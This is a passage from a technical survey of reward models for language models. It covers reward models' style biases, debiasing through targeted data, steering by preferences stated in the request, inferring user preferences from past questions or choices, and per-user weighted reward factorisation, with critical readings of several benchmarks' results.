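Reward models' leanings on surface features come partly from the preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork. When only one of the two answers used a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. A slight preference in the data can become a strong one in the model. Across all five features, the correlation on the rewritten pairs was +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices.

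Vagueness, length and sycophancy showed no such clear advantage in the training pairs, yet the reward models still favoured vague answers far more than people did. This preference may come from the base models, or from another trait that often accompanies vagueness in the data. The study was not designed to separate these explanations, since all four reward models shared one training set.

The researchers then tried to remove these leanings by changing the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, such as jargon or padding, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the label, so the answer with the feature was always the rejected one. After further training on these pairs, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench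 scores hardly changed. Results improved most for vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration rose by about 4 to 5 points for lists and sycophancy, because the models had not overvalued these features before and the new pairs pushed them too far against them.

This shows that a modest amount of targeted data can shift a style leaning, whatever its origin. The 2026 paper by Christian and colleagues does not show the same for inherited values. Their own runs show only that a large amount of general preference data narrows one gap between two model families. They call for targeted methods such as filtering, reweighting and adding data, and cite earlier work on filtering pretraining data. They also cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues (2026), who tracked chatbots' value trade-offs through RLHF and found the same pattern, with differences between base models that were largest at the start and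 narrowed but did not disappear.

Even with a neutral reward model, the policy would still be tied to its own base model's leanings, because reinforcement learning penalizes it for moving away from that starting point. The base model can thus affect the final answers through both the reward model's scores and this penalty.

Debiasing also conflicts with personalisation. Training a reward model on pairs in which jargon always loses teaches it to score jargon lower for everyone, including specialists. Likewise, a reward model that ranked agency and communion equally would not be adapted to a user who cares most about independence.

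### A first attempt to shift the scores with a description

Elle tried the simplest form of steering, putting a description of a person in front of the question. The descriptions covered 12 traits and 180 demographic groups and came in three forms: a short biography ("I was born as a female"), an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the trait together with its answer. If the descriptions worked, the scores should have moved towards the answers that members of the group had given.

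Describing the target group to the reward models changed them little. The effect sizes for the three forms of description were 0.09, 0.15 and 0.06, where 0.1 conventionally counts as small, and most of the models matched the group better without the description than with it. On a test of stereotypes, the descriptions made two of five models more likely to score the stereotyped sentence higher, made one less likely, and changed the other two only marginally.

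This result is discouraging, but the test was narrow. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and the seven models were scalar or similar scoring models not trained to use such descriptions. A demographic label is also a poor guide to a person's views. Women disagree on most of the questions in a Pew survey, so even a reward model that used the word "female" perfectly should rarely change its ranking. A user who states what kind of answer they want provides much stronger information.

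## Steering by a preference stated in the request

A user can steer a reward model without a profile or extra training by writing the preference into the prompt. If one user asks for a definition for a court filing and another asks for one for a class of teenagers, even a global reward model can score the same answer differently for each. This ought to be the easiest case because every reward model already takes the prompt as input. What the user writes there is also relevant to the question, whereas a written profile mixes relevant and irrelevant facts.

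### Reversing a verdict with one sentence

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested this with pairs of answers whose correct order reverses when the context changes. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, with one answer covering nutrition and history and the other covering the economics of the food industry. The context is either a criterion (a short statement of the features that matter) or a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business studies competition. Every pair appears with two opposite contexts, so a model that ignores the context gets half the cases right. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

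| | no context | criterion | scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B, scalar) | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B as judge | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| 7B scalar model fine-tuned on such pairs | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| People (100 cases each) | – | 97 | 95 |

UltraRM is an ordinary reward model that was not built to take a context, yet adding one sentence stating the preference raised its accuracy from chance to 88%. Elle's demographic descriptions barely affected UltraRM and six other models, so at least one of those seven can use a context when the preference is stated explicitly.

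The three models without special training scored 10 to 15 points lower with scenarios, while people scored only 2 points lower. With a scenario, the reader has to work out which features matter. Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap, although the test cases came from the same source as the training data. All the figures probably overstate performance, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset and the researchers designed it to avoid ambiguous cases.

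The models did worse when the context conflicted with ordinary notions of quality. On one test set, Llama 3 Instruct 8B agreed with the original labels in 88.3% of cases. Adding an instruction to rate poor answers higher should have lowered that agreement sharply, but it fell only to 86.5%. With the same instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 85.4% to 30.9%.

### Four requests for four styles

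RMGAP, a benchmark released in May 2026, applies the same idea to style preferences, with four answers per item instead of two. The preferred style determines which answer is correct, whereas general benchmarks tend to treat style as a distraction. For example, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, RMB, as a test of whether a model can find the better answer despite differences in length, formatting and style.

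Its developers began with 5,551 prompts from seven existing datasets and removed duplicates, non-English text and prompts that assign the chatbot a role. For each remaining prompt they chose four style profiles, each of which sets one of five levels for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. Chatbots from a pool of seven then wrote an answer to fit each profile and were told to keep the essential information the same. For mathematics and code, the developers checked the results automatically, so that a reward model could not choose between answers by correctness instead of style.

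They then had a language model write a new prompt for each answer, describing a situation in which only that answer would logically fit. A further step produced two paraphrases of each prompt. The finished test has 1,097 items on chat, writing, reasoning and safety, each with four answers and twelve prompts.

One item in the safety domain is about armed robbery. Its four requests come from

- someone drafting legal documents who needs a precise, objective definition,
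- someone planning a community workshop who has to keep teenagers interested,
- someone who has never heard of the crime and wants the basics without jargon, and
- someone who wants a detailed legal analysis of its elements, the usual methods and the reasons for heavy penalties.

The first answer is two formal sentences. The second is long and chatty and has the reader imagine a man walking into a bank with a gun. It suits the workshop but would be useless in the legal documents.

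The item also has some flaws. The developers told the prompt-writing model not to use style labels, but "objective" is one, and "no legal jargon" comes close. They also required any two profiles in an item to differ by at least 8 steps in total across the five dimensions, but the second and fourth profiles here differ by only 6, since both are verbose, non-technical and rigorously organised. Finally, the fourth answer fits its request better than the other three do, but it is not a good reply because it covers the elements of the crime and hardly mentions the usual methods.

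Language models also did the quality control, with two rating every item and GPT-5.1 settling their disagreements. The four prompts had to average at least 7 out of 10 for how strongly they favoured the intended answer, so a weak prompt could pass alongside three strong ones. Some reward model errors on RMGAP may therefore be cases where a person would also disagree with the label.

### Three ways of scoring the test

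Pairwise accuracy on RMGAP compares the fitting answer with each of the other three separately. Best-of-N accuracy is stricter because the model must score the fitting answer above all three, and guessing gives 25%. Zhou and colleagues proposed this measure in RMB in 2024 because it matches how Best-of-N selection works. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites RMB's finding that pairwise accuracy correlates only weakly with how well a reward model performs in use.

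Ranking consistency is the share of requests for which the model puts all four answers in the same order, correct or not, under all three wordings. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so random ranking would give 1 in 576, or about 0.2%.

Each of the four answers is the right one for exactly one of the four requests. A reward model that ignored the request and always ranked the answers the same way would therefore get 50% pairwise accuracy, 25% Best-of-N accuracy and 100% consistency. So a general preference for, say, wordy answers cannot raise a model's accuracy, and high consistency is desirable only in a model that is also accurate.

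### What 70% and 49% have to do with each other

The developers tested 24 configurations: eight scalar models, two implicit models, and fourteen combinations of a language model with a scoring method, which they classed as generative. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four answers together, had the best Best-of-N accuracy, at 49.27%. The two models scored almost the same on both measures.

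If the three comparisons behind each Best-of-N result were independent, a model that wins 70% of them would win all three 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. The observed rate is 49%, so successes on the same item are correlated. Much of this correlation comes from the format, because the same fitting answer appears in all three comparisons and a high score for it helps in each. A model that ranks the four answers at random puts the fitting one first 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% expected if the comparisons were independent.

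In a simple model of noisy scoring, the 70% accuracy RMGAP reports for pairwise comparisons is enough to predict roughly the drop it finds with four answers, to 49%. Suppose the scores of all four answers follow bell curves of the same width, and the curve for the fitting answer sits just high enough to win 70% of pairwise comparisons. That answer then scores highest of the four about 47% of the time. RMGAP instead interprets the drop as a sign that reward models struggle when they face several candidates.

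When Skywork doesn't rank the fitting answer first, it places that answer only slightly better than chance. The fitting answer wins 70% of its comparisons, or 2.1 out of three on average. Skywork ranks it first in 49% of cases, and these account for 1.47 of the 2.1 wins. The rest works out to about 1.2 wins per failure, compared with 1.0 if the answer landed at random in second, third or fourth place.

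### Scoring methods matter more than size

The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Model and method | pairwise | Best-of-N | consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of "yes, a good answer" | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
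| Qwen3-235B, grades each from 1 to 10 | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grades each from 1 to 10 | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

Qwen3-235B gains almost 12 points of pairwise accuracy when it ranks the answers together instead of grading them one by one. By comparison, replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with Qwen3-235B adds 3 points when each uses its better method.

The grading results probably understate the judges' ability. With whole-number grades, two answers often tie, and the Best-of-N formula counts a tie as a failure. When Llama-3.1-8B graded answers, it reached only 30.0% pairwise accuracy and 9.6% on Best-of-N, far below guessing. A model could not score that low just by ignoring the request, so ties are the most likely explanation.

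The generative judges' instructions were also a handicap. They list relevance, factual accuracy and helpfulness as criteria, but not whether an answer suits the user's situation. They also call for a response that addresses the query "comprehensively", which counts against short answers. A judge instructed to consider who is asking might well do better.

Implicit models did worst relative to their training. The scalar reward model and the DPO-trained chatbot versions of Tulu 3 are both built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The scalar version reached 62.7% pairwise accuracy, while the chatbot, used as an implicit reward model, reached 55.4%. But the two implicit models had consistency scores of 56% and 59%, about as high as those of the best scalar models. Since their accuracy was not far above chance, they seem to have mostly ranked responses in the same order regardless of the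 preference stated in the request.

Seven of the eight scalar models had consistency scores between 49% and 60%, so a change of wording altered their ranking for at least four requests in ten. Some of these changes may matter little to the user, because a swap between the two lowest answers counts as much as a change at the top. For judges that rank all four answers, the very low consistency may also be due to sensitivity to the order of the answers, which the developers shuffled before each ranking.

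Accuracy also varied by domain. The best scalar model reached 73% on chat and safety, 68% on writing and 66% on reasoning. The developers suggest that reasoning answers, such as derivations or code, leave less room for stylistic differences.

### Would a stronger judge do better?

The largest judges in the RMGAP results are Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from 2025. The developers used GPT-5.1 to check the test but did not run it, or any other leading commercial model, as a judge. The ceiling near 70% therefore applies only to open models of that generation.

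A related test suggests that reward models can get better at following a stated preference. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models a written principle, such as a preference for clear, concise language without jargon, along with the answers to rank. GPT-4.1 reached 82.5% pairwise accuracy, the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano 64.3%, and an older Skywork scalar model 63.0%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow principles reached 81.9% on principles it had not seen, up from 71.3% before training.

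These percentages are not on the same scale as RMGAP's, because the answers came from ten language models of differing ability and some were better than others under almost any principle. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, their model still scored 67.4%, so including them added about 14 points. GPT-4.1 had an advantage because it was one of four models whose consensus set the correct rankings, although two people checked each ranking.

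### Following an instruction or knowing a user

RMGAP's prompts contain everything a model needs, so a good score may reflect skill at following instructions more than ability to adapt to a person. The precise instruction-following domain of RewardBench 2 allows a rough check. Malik and colleagues added constraints such as "Answer without the letter u" to its prompts, and only one of the four answers to each prompt met the constraint. Four scalar models have scores on both benchmarks.

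| Scalar model | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | RMGAP, Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 49.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 45.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 46.6 |

The first three rows match almost exactly, partly by luck, because the instruction-following domain has only 160 prompts. The last model is about 16 points better than the first at obeying explicit constraints and slightly worse at matching style to a situation. The two skills seem to overlap only partly, though four models are too few to show how much.

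RMGAP tests only style, and only in English. Its answers are meant to agree in substance, so it can't show whether a reward model would rank a religious reply above a secular one for a user who asked for a religious reply. People wrote neither the answers nor the tailored prompts, and real users are often vaguer about what they want than those prompts are. Users would also have to repeat their preference in every new request.

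## Inferring what a user wants from past questions and conversations

Most people who use a chatbot never state their preferences in a request or a profile, but a developer may have a record of their past questions and their choices between answers. The questions show what interested a user, but only the choices show which answers the user liked, and they don't show why. Researchers have tested reward models with both kinds of record, and so far choices have given clearer gains than questions.

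### Questions whose askers explained what they wanted

To test whether a model can infer what a user wants from their history, evaluators need to know what the user wanted and hide it from the model. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) does this with posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Each post has a title that states the question and a longer text in which the asker describes their situation and what they hope to learn. The asker's earlier posts serve as the user profile. The model sees the title of the current post but not the longer text, which is kept for grading.

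Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro turned each hidden text into a rubric, a list of about five points that an answer should cover for that asker. Annotators compared 100 rubrics with the original texts and rated them 4.9 out of 5 on average. Salemi and Zamani removed factual questions with the same answer for everyone, and posts too vague to yield a rubric. The test set has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, on arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. In each subject area, the average profile contains more than 100 earlier posts.

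LaMP-QA is a test of written answers, and researchers still use it that way. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses it for all its experiments. LaMP-QA's rubrics are personal in a narrow sense, because they list what someone wanted to know about one problem on one occasion. They cover little of the moral and cultural values or the lasting style preferences that Ghate and colleagues tested.

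### Pairs that meet or avoid a rubric

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) turned the 2,830 questions into preference pairs. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the chosen answer with the asker's rubric in its prompt, and the rejected answer with instructions to avoid the points on the rubric. The rejected answer was meant to be good in general but wrong for this user, whereas other benchmarks often take rejected answers from a weaker model or insert errors into good ones.

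Five annotators divided the pairs among themselves and rated every answer from 1 to 5. Gemini used their comments to rewrite the answers they objected to, changing 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The table shows the range of average ratings across the three subject areas.

| | chosen answers | rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
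| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit to the asker's rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The rejected answers scored about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than the chosen ones on every general measure in every subject area, so the ratings do not quite support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the answers differ only in how well they suit the user. This gap is small next to the gap of about 3.4 points on the rubric, but a reward model that responds only to general quality could still use it to pick the chosen answer. The gap is hard to avoid, since an answer that leaves out what the user needs is less helpful.

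The two answers in each pair also differ more than most answers a reward model has to compare in practice. When Qwen 2.5 32B graded the answers against the rubric, it agreed with the human ratings on 97.5% of the pairs. Salemi and Zamani had used the same model to grade 100 pairs of ordinary personalised answers, where it agreed with people 73% of the time.

### What the headline scores measure

The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for some of the models. The last two rows are included for comparison.

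| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, generative | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| InternLM2 7B, scalar | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, generative | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scalar | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.1, generative | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| InternLM2 20B, scalar | 63.2 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| InternLM2 1.8B, scalar | 48.5 | 59.0 | 55.8 |
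| Classifier using only function words | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with the asker's rubric | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

The best result is Gemini-3-Flash's 75.94% on lifestyle questions. Gemini and the other off-the-shelf reward models in the table received only the question and the two answers, not the user's profile. Ma and colleagues chose this setting because ordinary reward models have not learned to use a profile. They also describe the scores as evidence that the models struggle with personalisation, but a model cannot adapt to a user it has no information about.

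The scores instead show how often a model's general idea of a good answer matches what the asker wanted. Each question has only one asker, so a model that ignores the user could in principle score 100%, as it could on general benchmarks. Here it could do so by predicting what people who ask such questions usually want. In one example, a rubric point about communicating with a supervisor matches ordinary professional advice, so a reward model can pick the right answer without knowing anything about the asker.

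Gemini's accuracy of 98 to 99% with the rubric shows that the labels are consistent and that a judge who knows the asker's wishes can apply them. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences. A better model may not be able to close this gap using the profile, because someone's earlier posts about gardening, for example, may contain no clue to what they want to know about a dispute with a landlord. The annotators worked from the rubrics, so their ratings don't show how well a person could choose from the history alone.

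The answers also differ partly in style. A simple classifier that counted only function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the chosen answer 61 to 65% of the time. A second classifier, which used features such as length and punctuation, did about as well. Ma and colleagues treat these results as reassuring because neither classifier exceeded 65%, but GPT-5.1 scored only 65.5% on arts questions. The similar scores do not prove that reward models rely on style, because the classifiers were trained on pairs from the benchmark and the reward models were not.

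A paraphrasing test gives better evidence that they mostly don't. When Qwen paraphrased every answer, the average accuracy of six scalar models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. But for three of the six, the accuracy reported before paraphrasing differs from the average of their headline scores by 5 to 7 points, more than any effect of the paraphrasing.

### Adding the history

Ma and colleagues then gave the reward models the ten earlier posts that a search model ranked as most relevant to the question, and accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to the models having been trained on prompts and answers without such material. This explanation fits scalar models best. Generative models are trained on long and varied prompts, so it is at least as likely that irrelevant posts distracted them.

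Reward models regained the accuracy they had without a profile, and often exceeded it, when a planner first converted the profile into a rubric. Salemi and Zamani originally introduced this method to help chatbots write answers. The planner is a language model trained on about 24,000 questions from LaMP-QA to produce the asker's actual rubric from a question and profile. For a new user, it predicts a rubric, which the reward model receives along with the question and answers.

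The planner may have achieved this recovery by finding evidence of the user's wishes in the history, or by learning from thousands of other rubrics what people generally want to know when they ask such a question. Learning what people generally want would improve accuracy without any personalisation. Testing a planner with no history, or with another user's history, would help to separate these explanations.

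Salemi and Zamani's own experiments, which graded written answers from 0 to 1, suggest that the history does contribute. With the planner, scores rose as the number of earlier posts increased from zero to ten. Without the planner, the effect of adding posts depended on which model wrote the answers.

| History and method | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.327 | 0.468 |
| Posts from a random user | 0.281 | 0.374 |
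| The asker's own posts | 0.400 | 0.471 |
| The asker's own posts and the planner | 0.457 | 0.534 |

The asker's posts alone improved Gemma's answers but made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's. Comparing the asker's posts with a random user's would exaggerate the benefit, because irrelevant posts made the answers worse than no posts.

Training reward models to use information about the user had mixed results. Ma and colleagues trained five types of reward model, with and without a description of each user, on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. The five included three existing methods, VPL, PAL and GPO, that learn a numerical representation of a user or group. Adding the description raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons when the base model was Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 5 of 15 when it was the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

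An ordinary Bradley-Terry model based on the 3B version, without the description, had the highest accuracy in every subject area, at 69 to 71%. Adding the description lowered its accuracy by 1 to 3 points. According to one appendix, the comparison withheld the profile, but according to another, this model still received some user context. It is unclear whether the best model received no information about the user or only lacked the description.

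### A ranking of six models

Ma and colleagues also claim that their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be in practice. They used six scalar models for Best-of-N selection and PPO training, then compared how the models ranked on each with how they ranked on the benchmark. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship, was 0.26 for Best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. With only six models, a random ranking would reach at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

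InternLM2 7B came first on the benchmark and in both practical tests. This explains much of the benchmark's stronger result on another measure, which gives most weight to the top of the ranking. But InternLM2 1.8B, which came last on the benchmark with scores not far from chance, came second in both practical tests. Ma and colleagues point out that about a thousand pairs per subject area are enough to measure each model's accuracy precisely. This doesn't make up for the small number of models.

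### SynthesizeMe and the reasons behind past choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) starts from users' choices between two answers, which StackExchange posts don't record. There are typically only 5 to 15 of these choices per user, and each choice can have several explanations. Someone who picked a short, cautious reply about vaccines may have liked its length, its caution or its stance.

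SynthesizeMe proposes explanations for a user's choices and tests them against the user's other choices. A language model receives a prompt and two answers from the user's history, but no other information about the user. It reasons about which answer the user might have preferred, then predicts the choice. SynthesizeMe keeps the reasoning only if the prediction was right. It repeats this procedure ten times on random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best helps to predict a few held-out choices.

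Next, the language model uses these explanations to write a persona, a short description of the user's tastes. An automatic optimiser improves the instructions for this step by testing them on other users. Finally, SynthesizeMe repeats the prediction exercise with the persona in the prompt and selects the past choices that work best as examples, again measured by accuracy on held-out choices. The persona and examples then go into the prompt of a generative reward model. They can also be extra input for training a scalar reward model.

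With so few choices, the held-out check is a weak filter. Suppose a user has three held-out pairs and each of ten sets of explanations predicts no better than a coin toss. Each set has a one in eight chance of predicting all three choices correctly, so if the sets are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one does.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini judged that 56% of the personas generated by a 70-billion-parameter model matched the statement of the person they described, and that 46 to 47% matched a random person's statement. The personas contain some information about the individual, but many are general enough to fit almost anyone. The most common themes in the personas of Chatbot Arena users were analytical depth and structured information, so the personas describe style more often than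 moral or political values.

### Comparing personal judges with a global model

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on their own benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, which has almost the same name as the later one by Ma and colleagues. It contains real choices by 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. The team kept only users with at least five preference pairs, and only prompts that GPT-4o-mini classified as suitable for personalisation. They also kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly, which makes it hard for a judge without user information to do much better than chance. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama models of two sizes.

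| Reward model and user information | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, none | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Judge, persona | 57.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Judge, examples | 55.1 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Judge, persona and examples | 57.9 | 62.0 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuned scalar, none | 68.3 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuned scalar, persona and examples | 69.7 | 72.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 |

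For the 70B judge, the improvement came from the examples, and a persona without them slightly lowered accuracy. The smaller judge benefited more from personas, especially when it used persona-writing instructions optimised with the 70B model. With examples and personas written using those instructions, it reached 61.6% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 55.2% on PRISM. Between 2 and 15 past choices, each additional choice raised the 70B judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena by about 0.8 points.

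The fine-tuned scalar models did much better than the judges, even without a persona. They are global reward models trained on thousands of choices from the same two populations. Adding SynthesizeMe's output changed their accuracy by less than the margin of error, which is about 5 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.7 for PRISM. Much of what the judges missed was therefore taste that users shared, although the filtering was meant to select cases where tastes differ. A personalised judge that beats an unpersonalised one may have learned something true of most users, so the better comparison is with a global model trained on the same population.

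SynthesizeMe scored only 58 to 62% on Personalized RewardBench with the 8B base model, about the same as the Bradley-Terry model. But Ma and colleagues had to change the method substantially because the benchmark has one question per user and no past choices. They replaced the tested explanations and selected examples with a summary of the user's earlier questions. Adding the summary changed accuracy by at most about a point with the 8B model and lowered it by 2 to 3 points with the 3B model. These results show that a persona based on questions transfers poorly, but they provide little evidence about the original method.

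### Rubrics written for one user and one question

A person may want a brief answer while driving and a long one at home, so a fixed persona may not suit every question. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model that uses a person's past choices to write a new persona and a weighted rubric for each question, then scores the answers against that rubric.

The researchers first trained the model on worked examples written by OpenAI's o3, after removing faulty ones. They then used reinforcement learning, with one reward for ranking the chosen answer first and another, from a judge, for covering the user's stated preferences. The model did not receive these preferences directly and had to infer them from a limited number of past choices. A last stage of training added more of the difficult pairs.

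On PersonalRewardBench, the 8B version reached 72.7% accuracy for Chatbot Arena and 65.3% for PRISM. A global Bradley-Terry model of the same size, which uses no information about the user, scored 67.2% and 63.3%. Averaging 16 scores based on the user's own history with 8 based on the histories of similar users raised the method's accuracy to 75.9% and 68.1%. Some of this increase may come from averaging out random errors, which would help a global generative model too.

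A version that used only the histories of eight similar users provides stronger evidence that the user's own history matters. Its accuracy was 66.9% and 57.7%, about 6 and 8 points lower than with a single score based on the user's own history. The difference may overstate the benefit of personal history, since the wrong history can make results worse, as random profiles did in LaMP-QA.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also compared inferred preferences with stated ones, using o3 as the judge on a sample of PRISM. Accuracy was 62.4% without information about the user, 64.0% with a persona inferred from history, and 64.2% with the user's own description of how the chatbot should behave. Combining the persona and the description with the user's ratings of qualities such as factuality and creativity gave 66.2%. History was about as useful as a general statement of preferences, but neither helped much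 alone. *EpiPersona* (2026) separates a user's stable preferences from those that apply only to the current conversation before predicting the next choice.

*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) infers rubrics from texts the user has written. A language model proposes simple criteria, such as opening with a personal anecdote, and discards any that the user's texts do not consistently meet. Some of the remaining criteria would still fit almost any competent text, so the model also learns, through reinforcement learning, to write rubrics that score the user's real text higher than other models' imitations.

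The score S of a text is the average degree to which it meets the criteria. The training signal builds on the following product over all the imitations, where κ is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)):

product of σ(κ · [S(user's text) − S(imitation)])

If κ is 10 and the user's text scores 0.9, an imitation that scores 0.7 contributes a factor of 0.88, and one that also scores 0.9 contributes a factor of 0.5. A rubric therefore loses much of its reward if it fails to separate even one good imitation from the user's text.

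Such a rubric suits a model that drafts emails or reviews in the user's name. It's a less reliable guide to the answers the user wants, because someone who writes short, informal questions may still want long, careful replies.

### Histories about something else

All these methods work only if the history contains some sign of the preference. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where that sign is indirect. The language models it tests write answers or classify users and are not reward models, but a reward model would have to make the same inference before scoring an answer.

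The benchmark contains 3,504 invented users. OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote these users' conversations with a chatbot about work and hobbies. In one task, the user describes a distressing event. The earlier conversations never mention how the user likes to cope, so the model has to infer a personality trait from them, select a way of coping that psychological research associates with that trait, and write a supportive reply. In the other task, the model judges whether the user's job matches their leisure interests according to a standard theory of vocational interests.

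The table gives average accuracy in per cent across six language models. The fine-tuned models are a partly different group from the others.

| Information or training | Coping strategy | Job and interests |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 21.5 | 50.0 |
| Full history | 18.4 | 60.8 |
| Summary of the history | 24.2 | 62.2 |
| Fine-tuning on other users | 18.0 | 84.0 |

The full history lowered accuracy on coping strategies while a summary raised it slightly, much as raw posts and predicted rubrics had opposite effects on Personalized RewardBench. But the test set has only 128 users, so a 3-point difference is about four users. Both the full history and the summary helped on the other task, so raw history is not always harmful.

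In the coping task, the models mostly lacked knowledge of which strategies the benchmark associates with which traits. Finding the relevant evidence was a smaller difficulty. Two fine-tuned models scored 100% when the history stated the preferred strategy outright, but removing the need to infer the personality trait raised their accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. In a separate experiment, training models on worked reasoning that linked traits to strategies raised accuracy by 44 points.

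The associations between traits and preferred kinds of support describe averages, and a person with a given trait may want a different kind. Jiang and colleagues call the associations weak starting assumptions for users who have given no better evidence, and warn that they should not override what a user says directly. A reward model that learned them could score well on the benchmark by applying stereotypes, but it would misjudge users who differ from others with the same trait.

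## Reward models with learned parameters for each user

A reward model can store a user's taste as a short list of numbers learned from the user's past choices, rather than as a written persona or rubric. These numbers can capture a taste that nobody has described. They also suit scalar reward models, which hardly responded to the written descriptions in Elle's test.

Training a separate reward model for every user would be the most direct approach, but most users supply only a few comparisons, and a reward model typically needs thousands, as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025). Xie and colleagues describe how to make up for this shortage by using preferences that users share, as recommender systems do.

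The methods below divide the reward model's parameters into a large set shared across users and a small set for each user. Developers first fit the shared set to the choices of many users. For a new user, they keep the shared set fixed and fit only the personal set to that user's few preference pairs.

### A user as a set of weights

The simplest personal set is a list of weights. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld and colleagues, whose method is called PReF, both write the personalised score as a weighted sum of base rewards:

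r(x, y, u) = w₁ · R₁(x, y) + w₂ · R₂(x, y) + … + w_B · R_B(x, y)

The base rewards R₁ to R_B are the same for everyone, and the weights w₁ to w_B are specific to user u. Training adjusts the base rewards and all the users' weights together to lower the Bradley-Terry loss on each user's own choices, without anyone deciding in advance what the base rewards should measure.

The idea comes from recommender systems. Users' preferences can be represented as a table with a row for each user, a column for each possible answer, and a score in each cell. Most of the scores are unknown because each user has compared only a few answers. They can be estimated if every row is a mixture of the same few patterns, which are the base rewards.

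In LoRe's experiments, each base reward was a linear function of the 4,096 numbers that an existing Skywork reward model uses to represent a prompt and answer. LoRe requires the weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1, whereas PReF allows any weights but penalises large ones. Without the penalty, training is unstable, because doubling every base reward and halving every weight leaves all the scores unchanged. More generally, many different sets of base rewards fit the same data equally well, so a learned base reward need not match any quality people have a name for.

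*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses the same design and calls the base rewards "reward features".

### What three choices reveal about one user

Suppose there are two base rewards, one higher for concise answers and one higher for warm answers. The user's weights are w for concision and 1 − w for warmth, so a single number describes the user. The table shows three invented choices. Each gap is the chosen answer's base reward minus the rejected answer's.

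| Choice | Gap in concision | Gap in warmth | The weighted sum favours the chosen answer if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | w > 0.33 |
| 2 | −1 | +3 | w < 0.75 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | w > 0.50 |

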